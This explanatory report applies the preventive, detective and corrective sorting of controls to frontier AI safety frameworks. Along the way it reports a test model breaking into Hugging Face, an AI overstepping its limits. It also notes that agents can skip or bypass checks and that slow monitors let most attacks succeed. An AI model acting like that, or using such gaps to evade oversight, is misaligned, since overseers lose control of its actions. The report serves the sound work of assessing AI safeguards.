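# Preventive and detective controls in frameworks for managing frontier AI risk

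## What are preventive, detective and corrective controls?

A control, or safeguard, is any measure meant to lower the likelihood or severity of a harm. Auditors and security engineers sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops a harmful event from happening. A detective control reveals the event, or early signs of it, but does not stop it by itself. A corrective control limits, reverses or repairs the damage, or closes the gap that let the event through. Accountants and network engineers have used these categories for decades. The categories can now help readers assess whether the safeguards that AI developers describe would stop a serious harm or would mostly alert someone to it.

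Suppose a firm pays its suppliers by bank transfer. Its payment software blocks any transfer over $10,000 until two people approve it. At the end of each month, a bookkeeper who has no part in paying bills compares the bank statement with the firm's records, a check accountants call a reconciliation. When money has been sent wrongly, the firm asks the recipient or the bank to return it.

Now suppose a clerk enters the same $40,000 invoice twice. If one of the signatories spots the duplicate, the two-signature rule has prevented the second payment. If both miss it, the bookkeeper finds two transfers against one invoice, perhaps three weeks later. Detecting the error doesn't recover the money, so getting the $40,000 back from the supplier is the corrective control. The firm might also change the software to reject repeated invoice numbers, which corrects the weakness that allowed the error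 and prevents duplicates from the next invoice onward.

### Where the sorting comes from

All three ideas appear in the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which required public companies to keep a system of internal accounting controls. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, the Act requires companies to limit access to assets to people management has authorized, to compare recorded assets with the actual ones at reasonable intervals, and to act on any differences. The first requirement is a preventive control, the second is detective, and the third is corrective. In 1992 a group of professional bodies known as COSO published a general framework for internal control, which describes control activities as preventive or detective. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required most large public companies to have an outside auditor examine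 their controls over financial reporting.

*AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard that sets the rules for that examination, defines preventive and detective controls by their objectives. Preventive controls are meant to keep errors or fraud that could lead to a misstatement in the accounts from occurring, while detective controls are meant to find errors or fraud that have already occurred.

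The standard has no corrective type, probably because the audit's purpose is to avoid materially wrong accounts. If the bookkeeper finds the duplicate payment before the firm closes its books, the firm can fix the entry and investors never see the mistake. Timely detection can then be almost as effective as prevention, and PCAOB treats the two as alternatives when it defines a "material weakness" as a reasonable possibility that controls will neither prevent nor detect a material misstatement in time. A control's type therefore depends on which harmful event is chosen: the monthly reconciliation is detective if the event is money leaving the bank, and preventive if it is the publication of false accounts.

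Information security uses all three types. Its best-known catalogue of controls is ISO/IEC 27002, published as ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27002* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the standard, traces it through a British standard of the 1990s to an internal security manual at the oil company Shell. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls and tags each with five attributes, one of which is "control type". In the Indian national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), which has the same wording, control type is a way to view controls by when and how they modify risk in relation to an information security incident. A preventive control is intended to keep the incident from occurring, a detective control acts when it occurs, and a corrective control acts afterwards.

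A control can have more than one tag. The Bureau of Indian Standards text tags segregation of duties, which means splitting a task so that no one person can complete it alone, as preventive only. It tags contact with the authorities as preventive and corrective. Threat intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about likely attackers, has all three tags. Organizations may ignore the tags or invent their own, and IsecT considers some of the assignments arbitrary. The tags are most useful for sorting controls, and they don't indicate how well a control works. Safeguards around an AI model can be even harder to assign to one type.

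### A sound design that nobody is running

ISO/IEC define a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and note that controls may not always have the intended effect. They add that an information security policy can only maintain risk, whereas compliance with the policy can modify it. Auditors have more developed terms for this difference between a rule and its effect.

Design effectiveness is whether a control would meet its aim if it worked as described. Operating effectiveness is whether the control ran as designed over the period in question. The PCAOB requires auditors to test both, and the competence and authority of the people involved matter to each. If a second signatory approves every form without reading it, the control has failed in operation even though every form is signed.

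Suppose the firm moves to new payment software in March. An administrator switches off the second approval for a weekend so that old records will load without errors, and forgets to switch it back on. From then until December, one clerk can send any sum to anyone. The control's design has not changed: the written policy still requires two signatures, and staff who have not noticed that the second approval is off will describe the rule in good faith to anyone who asks.

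This is why the kind of evidence matters. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. In the example, an auditor would learn nothing useful from interviewing the finance team but would find the fault in minutes by putting through a test payment with a single approval. Tests over a longer period also provide stronger evidence. For AI safeguards, the nearest equivalent to re-performing the control is a determined attempt to get past them.

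A control can also fail because of its design, even when it operates exactly as written. If the software requires two signatures only for payments above $10,000, a dishonest clerk can steal $40,000 by sending five payments of $8,000.

The PCAOB judges the severity of a deficiency by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a misstatement, and by how large the misstatement could be. Severity does not depend on whether a misstatement has actually occurred, so nine months without a second signature is a serious fault even if every clerk was honest. The board also accepts that a control can count as effective despite an occasional deviation.

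The same distinction applies to reports on a company's suppliers. A firm that outsources its payroll, for instance, may rely on a report by the payroll company's own auditor. The Center for Audit Quality explains that a "type 1" report covers the description and design of the controls, while a "type 2" report also covers their operating effectiveness. A customer with only the type 1 report knows that the controls are well designed, but not whether anyone follows them.

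### Why auditors want a mix, and why one of them starts with prevention

The PCAOB notes that effective internal control often combines preventive and detective controls. One reason is that the two types fail differently. Requiring two signatures works because two people are less likely to collude than one is to cheat, and less likely to make the same mistake. But the two can still collude, and a senior manager can order them both to sign. The Center for Audit Quality warns that collusion or management override can defeat controls, however well designed. A reconciliation by someone outside the payment process may catch what the signatories let through. It also shows whether the preventive control is working, since repeated duplicate payments in the bank statement are a sign that somebody has stopped checking.

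Detective controls sometimes have to replace preventive ones. A business with three employees may not have enough people to separate duties, so the Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests monitoring of activities, audit trails and management supervision instead. Auditors do not object to such substitutes on principle, since the PCAOB instructs them to choose which controls to test based on whether they sufficiently address the risk, alone or together, and not on how they are labelled.

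The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is firmer about which type of control should come first. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, sets the rules for those agencies. This edition replaced the 2014 one, took effect with fiscal year 2026, and puts new emphasis on prioritizing preventive controls. Managers are to consider preventive controls first and detective controls next, and may use both where a risk calls for it, especially when the unwanted event is likely.

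GAO's reasons are that preventive controls generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources and are generally effective against fraud and improper payments (those an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount). In the payment example, a second look at an invoice takes a few minutes, while recovering $40,000 may take months of letters and legal work. Another reason to favor prevention is that, as the Green Book notes elsewhere, people who commit fraud also try to conceal it, which makes detection difficult.

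GAO's guidance is general advice about public money, and it tells managers to prioritize prevention "where appropriate". In the rare case where prevention would be better but an agency cannot put it in place, it advises them to make their detective controls stronger and faster. Detection can also prevent wrongdoing, because people who expect to get caught may not try it.

GAO's Green Book defines detective controls more broadly than the other sources do, as controls that both discover an unwanted event and correct it promptly. Their effectiveness therefore depends on how quickly corrective action is taken, whether it addresses the event itself or the process flaw that led to it. Separating detection from correction, as ISO/IEC 27002 does, is useful when assessing a safety claim because the assessor then has to ask who acts on an alarm and how fast.

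Timing also explains why the same tool can appear under two headings. GAO lists data matching (comparing one set of records with another) as a preventive control when an agency does it before paying a benefit, and as a detective control when the agency does it afterwards. The computation may be identical in both cases.

### Frontier AI and its safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers worry about two broad sources of harm. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model for a harmful end, such as getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The other is misalignment, in which the model itself acts against the intent of its developers or users, for example by disabling a check on its own work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others publish frontier safety frameworks that describe how they will manage these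 risks, including which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will apply. The safeguards are usually stricter for more capable models. In an auditor's terms, a framework is mostly a statement of design, and an auditor would need separate evidence that the safeguards were running at a given time.

### When nobody can refund the error

When GAO asks managers to estimate how much a risk matters, the factors include the size, pace and duration of its impact. Those factors also affect how much protection a detective control can give. A rough formula helps to show why. Let *p* be the chance that prevention stops an attempt, *L* the loss if it succeeds, *d* the chance that someone detects the loss, and *r* the share of the loss that correction can then undo. The expected loss from one attempt is

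(1 − *p*) × *L* × (1 − *d* × *r*).

Suppose a firm has no preventive control (*p* = 0) and makes a $40,000 duplicate payment, and its reconciliation catches 95% of duplicates. If the supplier is honest and returns everything (*r* = 1), the expected loss is $2,000, which the firm could reasonably accept. If the payment instead goes to a thief who empties the account the same afternoon, and the firm recovers only 10% of whatever it detects (*r* = 0.1), the expected loss is $36,200. Perfect detection would reduce that loss by only $200, while a preventive check that stopped half of such attempts would reduce it by $18,100. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. As *r* approaches zero, better detection does almost nothing to reduce the current loss, and its remaining value lies in deterring or preventing the next one.

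Pace matters because *r* usually falls with time. The useful measure is time to harm, the time between the first detectable sign and the point at which damage can no longer be avoided. A monthly reconciliation is too slow to stop a thief who needs an afternoon, but an alert within minutes might let the bank freeze the transfer. Size matters too. A firm can treat small errors as a running cost and learn from each of them, but it cannot apply the lesson from a single loss that bankrupts it. An average across many payments is therefore a poor guide to what the firm can bear, and the residual risk, what remains once the controls are in place, may be unacceptable even though losses are rare.

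Some harms that frontier developers worry about have all of these features. If a model gives a user working instructions for a pathogen, closing the user's account does not take them back. A developer also cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once the thief has passed it on. Other harms unfold slowly enough for detection to be very useful. Someone who needs weeks of help from a model to prepare an attack may give signs of it in the first few days. If a reviewer sees them and cuts off access, the attack may never happen.

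## How can an AI safeguard be assigned to one type?

Assigning a safeguard to one type requires first naming the harmful event, because the same safeguard can detect one event and prevent another. For example, a reviewer who reads last week's conversations and cuts off a would-be attacker has detected misuse and may also have prevented an attack. Relative to the named event, a safeguard is preventive if it can stop the event beforehand, detective if it can only report it, and corrective if it repairs the damage afterwards.

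### Naming the event

Safety engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries often picture a risk with a bow-tie diagram. At its centre they put a "top event", the moment when control of a hazard is lost. DASA's *Chapter 14 Annex D*, guidance from Australia's defence aviation regulator, gives the example of an engine failure, when the aircraft is in an unsafe state but has not yet had an accident. Preventive controls go on one side of the top event, and recovery controls, which limit the consequences, go on the other. Wolters Kluwer's *The bowtie method*, a guide from a company that sells bow-tie software, calls the choice of top event largely subjective and pragmatic, and notes that analysts often reword it after finishing the rest of the diagram.

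The type assigned to an AI safeguard also depends on which event we choose to treat as the harmful one. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The model writes an answer, a classifier (here, a smaller model trained to recognize dangerous text) flags it, and the system withholds it. The classifier prevented the harmful event if that event is the answer reaching the user, but it acted too late if the event is the model writing the answer.

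The developer then bans the user's account. The ban is corrective for the misuse that triggered it, because it comes afterwards and closes the gap the user exploited. It is also preventive for the user's next attempt, if the user can't open another account.

This flexibility makes it easy to overstate how preventive a list of safeguards is. If the harmful event is a mass-casualty attack, almost everything a developer does counts as preventive, even a monthly review of old logs, because it happens before the attack. Calling a safeguard preventive therefore means little without naming the event it is meant to prevent.

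A sensible default is the last event that the developer can still control. For a chatbot, that is usually a dangerous answer reaching a user. For an AI agent, which carries out tasks through actions such as running code and sending email, it is a harmful action taking effect. For theft, it is a copy of the weights leaving the developer's servers. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, states that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and can decide only on the basis of what it observes. Once an answer is on the user's screen, the developer no longer controls what the user does with it.

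### Stopping the event or only reporting it

DASA does not count a fire detection system as an effective control because it only detects the danger, but it does count an automatic system that also puts the fire out. Many AI safeguards also combine detection with another action, and their type depends on that action. A classifier is preventive if it withholds an answer and detective if it only logs a score. If a reviewer later suspends the account because of that score, a detective control has triggered a corrective one, and either can fail while the other works.

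Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a related distinction between "control" and "oversight", which they say people often use interchangeably. They use "control" more narrowly to mean technical and operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and are intended to prevent failures, such as sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy. It mostly aims to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid them.

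Control in this sense is close to what auditors call preventive control, but oversight includes both preventive and remedial measures. For instance, letting people appeal against an automated decision is remedial, while red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can happen before anyone is harmed. Manheim and Homewood classify red-teaming as preventative oversight, but say it "ultimately requires control". If a red team gets past a model's refusals, the finding protects people only once the developer retrains the model, adds a filter or delays the release.

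Anomaly detection can be preventive or detective, depending on when the alert arrives. Manheim and Homewood call it preventive in their discussion, where people receive an alert and can step in, but their table of methods lists it with logging as an after-the-fact management review. Both classifications can be right, because an alert may lead to prevention if it arrives while someone can still intervene, but usually won't if it arrives a day later.

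The label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects faulty products. If the line and the inspector are separate systems, the inspector corrects the line's failures after they happen. If they are one system, the inspection helps it avoid shipping faulty products. By the same logic, a model that considers an unacceptable answer in its reasoning and drops it before replying has a working control. If a user later retrains the model to remove its refusals, that control has failed, rather than never having existed.

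### Checking an agent's action before it runs

For agents, a safeguard's type depends mainly on whether it checks an action before or after the action happens. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, distinguish two modes. In prospective mode, software intercepts every action an agent proposes and evaluates it before it runs. In retrospective mode, which they call "purely detective", the software only receives logs of completed actions, so it can raise an alert but cannot prevent the action.

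An agent might read a confidential database and then propose to email a report outside the company. Neither step is necessarily a violation by itself, so the check has to consider the agent's history. Kaptein and colleagues write each rule as a function of the agent's identity, its steps so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what the organization's agents have done. The function returns a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action would break the rule.

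One of their rules scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has touched. If that data rates 4 out of 5, the email scores 0.8. If another rule gives it 0.5, the combined score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9, which is the chance of breaking at least one rule if the two are independent. The software can then send the email, pause it (for example, to ask a person for approval) or block it. In retrospective mode, the software calculates the same score, but only after the email has been sent.

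Some safeguards can be either detective or preventive, depending on a setting. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting new rules in "flag-only" mode to see how they would affect legitimate work before letting them block anything. If an organization never turns on blocking, the control remains detective, though it may look preventive in the documentation. In other cases, the organization can't choose. For example, a company that uses another firm's agent may receive the agent's logs but have no way to intercept its actions.

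Kaptein and colleagues also explain why some common measures fall short of interception. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a violation less likely but cannot stop one. Removing the agent's permission to send email prevents violations by email but also blocks every harmless email. An agent can skip a check that it is supposed to call. Even a mandatory check covers only the actions that pass through it, and an agent that can write and run code might bypass it.

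Two of the three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops such software, and their paper reports no experiments. Kyvvu's current scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violations. The paper is useful for explaining how these controls work, but it isn't evidence of their effectiveness.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, reserves this kind of check for cases where software can observe the event in advance, the rule is definite, the interruption is tolerable and a later review would be too late. For an agent that buys supplies, the rule "purchases above €5,000 require human approval" meets these conditions. Koch leaves "supplier ranking should remain fair" mainly to design, audits and human review because it does not meet them.

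### When detection prevents harm

An after-the-fact monitor can still prevent harm if the harm develops slowly enough. The monitor has to flag the activity, the response has to work, and both have to happen within the time to harm. Let *f* be the chance of a flag, *w* the chance that the response works, and *t* the chance that flag and response together beat the time to harm. Then:

share prevented = *f* × *w* × *t*

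Suppose attackers hijack coding agents to steal customer records. A monitor flags 95% of these attempts from the agents' logs. Staff then revoke the agent's credentials, which cuts it off 90% of the time. Flagging and revoking take half an hour in total, and only one theft in five takes longer than that. Together they prevent 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.171, or about 17%, of the thefts. The developer could truthfully report that its monitor catches 95% of attacks, even though about five in six succeed.

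Even a perfect monitor would raise the share of thefts prevented only to 18%. If staff responded in time for 80% of the thefts, the share would rise to 68%. A blocking monitor checks each action before allowing it, so the response is always in time (*t* = 1). With the other figures unchanged, it would prevent 85.5% of thefts.

The flag rate also has to account for activity the monitor doesn't cover. Manheim and Homewood suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a simple metric for supervision when nothing better exists. If the monitor in the example reads only half of the agents' logs, its overall flag rate is 47.5% and the share prevented falls below 9%.

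Multiplying averages can mislead if the three chances are linked. Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and always finish within half an hour. The monitor then stops none of them, however many it flags, and prevents attacks only by the slower half. If the skilled attackers also do the most damage, 17% greatly overstates the reduction in harm. Strictly, *t* should be the chance that a flag comes in time, and *w* the chance that the response works after a timely flag.

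Guards at nuclear sites must also respond before an intruder finishes. Matter's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training text from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, defines a system's effectiveness as the probability that guards interrupt an intruder, multiplied by the probability that they then overcome the intruder. Interruption depends on the "critical detection point", the last sensor on the intruder's route that leaves the guards enough time to respond. Alarms after that point don't raise the estimated probability of interruption. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency divides interruption into an alarm, successful communication with the response force, and the force's arrival before the intruder finishes.

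Matter rates a whole site by its weakest route, which also makes sense when attackers can choose between several accounts or products. According to the course slides, their shortcut for scoring a single route is "now-discredited", and analysts would normally simulate a detailed attack. The formula for AI monitoring has a similar limitation. It is good for finding the weakest term, but a realistic test of the whole chain is better evidence of what the monitor prevents.

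### Sorting common safeguards

Developers usually group their safeguards differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes five families:

- Capability limitation tries to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model.
- Behavioral alignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave well when it acts by itself.
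- Detection and intervention looks for signs of harmful use or behavior and responds to them.
- Access control governs who can use a model and what the model itself can reach.
- Supporting ecosystem measures help governments and other organizations defend themselves.

The table below applies the sorting procedure to eleven common safeguards and shows where each fits in the Forum's scheme.

| Safeguard | Harmful event | Type for that event | Forum's family |
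|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (removing dangerous material before training) | Dangerous answer reaches a user | Preventive | Capability limitation |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge after training) | Dangerous answer reaches a user | Preventive | Capability limitation |
| Refusal training | Dangerous answer reaches a user | Preventive | Behavioral alignment |
| Blocking classifier | Dangerous answer reaches a user | Preventive | Detection and intervention |
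| Access tiers (more capability for vetted users) | Unvetted person uses a restricted capability | Preventive | Access control |
| Sandbox | Agent's action affects outside systems | Preventive | Access control |
| Weight security | Thief copies the weights | Preventive | Outside the five |
| Logging | Harmful answer or action takes effect | Detective, if someone checks the logs | Detection and intervention |
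| After-the-fact monitor | Harmful answer or action takes effect | Detective | Detection and intervention |
| Shutdown of a running agent | Harmful action takes effect | Corrective | No clear place |
| Model withdrawal | Users misuse a released model | Corrective | No clear place |

Seven of the eleven are meant to be preventive, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behavior in all contexts.

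The Forum's families mostly describe how a safeguard works, so a family can contain more than one type. The detection and intervention family is the most mixed, with responses that include blocking an answer before the user sees it, ending a session, passing content to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police. If a developer says only that it uses "detection and intervention", readers can't tell whether it stops dangerous answers or finds out about them later.

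Ecosystem measures also include more than one type of control. If the harmful event is the release of a pathogen, screening orders for synthetic DNA is preventive, because it may keep an attacker from getting the materials. Testing wastewater for the pathogen is detective, and protective equipment limits the damage. In each case the developer may only be supporting other people's work, so its contribution is hard to measure.

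The Forum leaves out organizational security, so the table has no family for weight security. This omission is reasonable for a report on models and the systems around them, but a reader using the five families as a checklist would miss the main protection against theft.

Several safeguards change type depending on which event is considered. Shutting down an agent while it is deleting a set of files is corrective for the files already gone and preventive for the rest. Manheim and Homewood accordingly list shutdown procedures under control. Withdrawing a model likewise prevents future misuse, but only if the developer hosts it. If the developer has published the weights, other people can keep running their copies, and the developer generally cannot monitor how they use them.

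*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, sorts some of the same safeguards differently, using five types: preventive, detective, containment, corrective and recovery. It puts sandboxes under containment because they limit the effects of a successful attack. That is consistent with the table if the event is an attacker taking over the agent, since a sandbox does not stop the takeover. The review puts logging under recovery because logs support the response to an incident. Neither choice is wrong, but someone comparing two lists of "preventive" safeguards should first check that both use the same event.

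### Evaluations, deterrence and human approval

A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. It doesn't change the model, so by itself it is a detective control. Under the frameworks that the Forum describes, a worrying result means that the developer must apply safeguards and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable before continuing training or deployment. If the developer holds the model back until it has made that judgment, the evaluation and the decision together form a preventive control against releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

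An evaluation counts as a preventive control only if its result arrives before the model's release and someone has the authority to delay that release. If the company would release the model on the same day with the same safeguards whatever the result, the evaluation has prevented nothing. An evaluation just before public release may also be too late to prevent harm inside the company, where staff may already have been using the model.

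Deterrence is harder to classify because it works through people's expectations. Manheim and Homewood note that reviewing failures can give managers a reason to reduce risks beforehand, help a firm avoid repeating a failure and warn other firms. Such a review is detective or corrective for the failure it examines, and can be preventive only for later ones.

In the formula, deterrence reduces the number of attempts and leaves the share prevented unchanged. Suppose 100 people would try to misuse a model and the monitor stops 17% of attempts, so about 83 succeed. If the prospect of a ban deters 40 of the 100, about 50 succeed. This large benefit would be hard to demonstrate, because people who decide not to try leave no record and some of them may have moved to another developer's model. Deterrence also works only on people who expect to be caught and care about the penalty, which may not be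 true of an attacker with a supply of throwaway accounts.

Human approval seems to be the simplest safeguard to classify. It is preventive because a person sees the proposed action before it runs and can refuse it. It can fail in operation if the person approves actions without checking them, like a signatory who approves every form without reading it. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a person only as a formality. Kaptein and colleagues add that busy agents can produce more requests than people can review, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval stage through steps that each look harmless.

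According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar action. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that runs before the command would have blocked 89% of the same commands.

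These are a developer's figures about its own product, and people might be more careful with their own files than in a test environment. But OpenAI has seen similar habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. In its internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had given standing approval to every command beginning with "python", which can start almost any program. Those commands now run without review, even though the product still has an approval step.

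People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks them less often and about bigger decisions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some of those plans for their quality and not their safety. Even so, the difference is some reason to keep human approval for a few important decisions and leave routine commands to an automated check. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

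## Which types of control do developers' safety frameworks promise?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all promise preventive controls in their safety frameworks, and their promises are firmest for misuse and the theft of model weights. For misaligned action, Anthropic mainly promises to monitor its models and publish what it finds, while developers in general tend to describe research plans instead of specific safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commits to a figure for how often a safeguard must work. Most developers also set conditions under which they would pause work on a model, a preventive control whose strength depends on those conditions.

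### The texts in force

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, reaching version 3.4 in July.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, with version 2 dating from April 2025 and most of the content from December 2023. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document because it no longer fit the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the highest one. No replacement framework appears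 to have come out by early December.

The version of Google DeepMind's framework considered here is 3.0. The evaluation group METR quotes it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all test their models against capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a way of causing it that has no precedent. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Anthropic has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological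 weapons, help with new types, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

### Sorting the promises

The table uses the default events from the previous section: a dangerous answer reaching a user, a copy of the weights leaving the developer's servers, and a harmful action taking effect.

| Developer | Risk | Promised safeguards by type | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|
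| Anthropic | Misuse | Preventive: blocking classifiers, access controls. Detective: red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence | Firm: Anthropic will "maintain or improve" them, but details may change |
| Anthropic | Theft of weights | Mostly preventive: existing security controls | Firm for the existing level; stronger security is a goal or a recommendation |
| Anthropic | Misaligned action | Detective: monitoring, alignment assessments, central logs | Firm on publishing reports; central logging is a goal |
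| OpenAI | Misuse | Preventive: no deployment of a High model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Firm rule; OpenAI chooses the safeguards |
| OpenAI | Theft of weights | Preventive: "appropriate security controls" while a High model is in development | Firm on having controls; no fixed level |
| OpenAI | Misaligned action | Preventive in aim: safeguards during development of a Critical model | Firm rule; OpenAI chooses the safeguards |
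| Google DeepMind | Misuse | Preventive: limits on access and model behavior | Tied to capability levels, with conditions for halting deployment |
| Google DeepMind | Theft of weights | Preventive: security against increasingly capable thieves | Tied to capability levels |
| Google DeepMind | Misaligned action | Detective: evaluation against misalignment levels. Preventive: a halt if mitigations fall short | Tied to capability levels, with conditions for halting development |

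OpenAI's entries are mostly rules about when safeguards must be in place. Such a rule is preventive if OpenAI holds a model back until those safeguards are in place, but outsiders can't tell from it which safeguards to expect. OpenAI could satisfy it with a blocking classifier, a strict access policy or, in principle, fast monitoring followed by a ban.

Anthropic names more of its safeguards. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, it promises classifiers "at least as robust as" its first generation, called Constitutional Classifiers. It also promises access controls that let trusted users bypass the classifiers for legitimate work. For new types of weapon, it promises to extend protections that are at least as strong to more kinds of request.

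On the web page where it keeps the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 plan with four layers of protection against misuse. The first two, access controls and classifiers that read requests and answers in real time, are preventive. The third is a slower, more thorough automated check that runs separately so that users don't have to wait for it. It is detective because it works after the fact. The fourth layer is first detective, because it looks for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), and then corrective, because it patches the weakness or retrains the classifiers.

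Even the real-time layer may not be purely preventive. Anthropic planned for the classifier to update its score as the model writes. If a product also shows the text as the model writes it, the classifier can block only what the user has not yet seen. This matters more if the dangerous detail comes early in the answer.

The same plan lists seventeen security measures. Many are preventive, such as requiring more than one person to authorize access to the weights and allowing only approved software on staff computers. Some are detective, such as central analysis of logs and "honeypots", which are decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them and can include fake model weights. Anthropic labelled all of these descriptions non-binding, so they are examples of how a company might meet its commitments, and Anthropic could drop any one measure without breaking a promise.

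A firm commitment can also be narrow. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard must stop from stealing model weights. It reasoned that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This may be reasonable for biological weapons, where the number of people with access matters a great deal.

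### Misaligned action, where detection dominates

Anthropic's own plan for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings is to write regular Risk Reports that describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. These reports can reveal a problem to outsiders, but they can't stop a model from disabling a check on its own work.

Anthropic plans further controls for when AI can automate research. It aims to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for concerning behavior by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans systematic alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave. Both controls are detective until someone acts on the findings.

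Anthropic's policy lists further preventive measures in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry. These include restricting what models can reach, dividing up access within companies, and reviewing code. Anthropic uses these recommendations to guide its planning but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic does have preventive controls against its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates "asynchronous monitoring" from "blocking interventions", which include sandboxes, code reviews and blocking classifiers. OpenAI likewise sets out sandboxing for research, close monitoring for internal use, and blocking safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Both companies describe more prevention in these documents than they promise in their frameworks.

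Anthropic's policy requires it either to keep its practices in line with what it describes in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes. For example, Anthropic could report that a sandbox cuts its research agents off from the internet and later replace the sandbox with a monitor, provided it disclosed the change. However, the policy also says the company should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk. Outsiders might learn of the swap only in the next report, three to six months later.

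Anthropic's industry recommendations also allow detection to replace prevention. Against misuse of known types of weapon, Anthropic recommends restrictions on model behavior "and/or" measures for quickly detecting and acting on violations. It also uses "and/or" for monitoring or restricting models inside a company. A developer that relied wholly on detection would still have to make a strong case that attackers could not reliably evade it. But the recommendations set no time limit for "quickly", and a user who needs only one answer may have it before the developer acts.

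When version 2 of OpenAI's framework came out, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint. It welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use, which the previous version had covered in one sentence, but called the proposed directions for safeguards against misalignment "quite concerning/inadequate".

### How well must a safeguard work?

A promise to have a classifier gives little assurance if the classifier can miss most attacks. An auditor would want to know what result counts as adequate, and the frameworks define this mainly in words rather than numbers.

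OpenAI judges safeguards by whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said version 2 sets stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance, and that the document therefore falls short of a real commitment. The objection seems right to the extent that two reviewers with the same test results could disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its word.

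Anthropic comes closer to a standard by using the first Constitutional Classifiers as a minimum. This minimum could be tested by running the same attacks against the old and new classifiers. But it is set relative to the old classifiers' performance, and if attackers improve, classifiers that do equally well on an old set of attacks will stop a smaller share of real attempts. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty by declining to guarantee results against "continually adaptive attackers".

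For protection against theft by well-resourced groups, Anthropic's industry recommendations refer to SL4, the second-highest of the research organization RAND's five security levels. This is more specific than "appropriate" security, but Anthropic says only that adequate protection "would likely mean" roughly that level. In its own plan, Anthropic promises effort, in the form of ambitious research projects on security.

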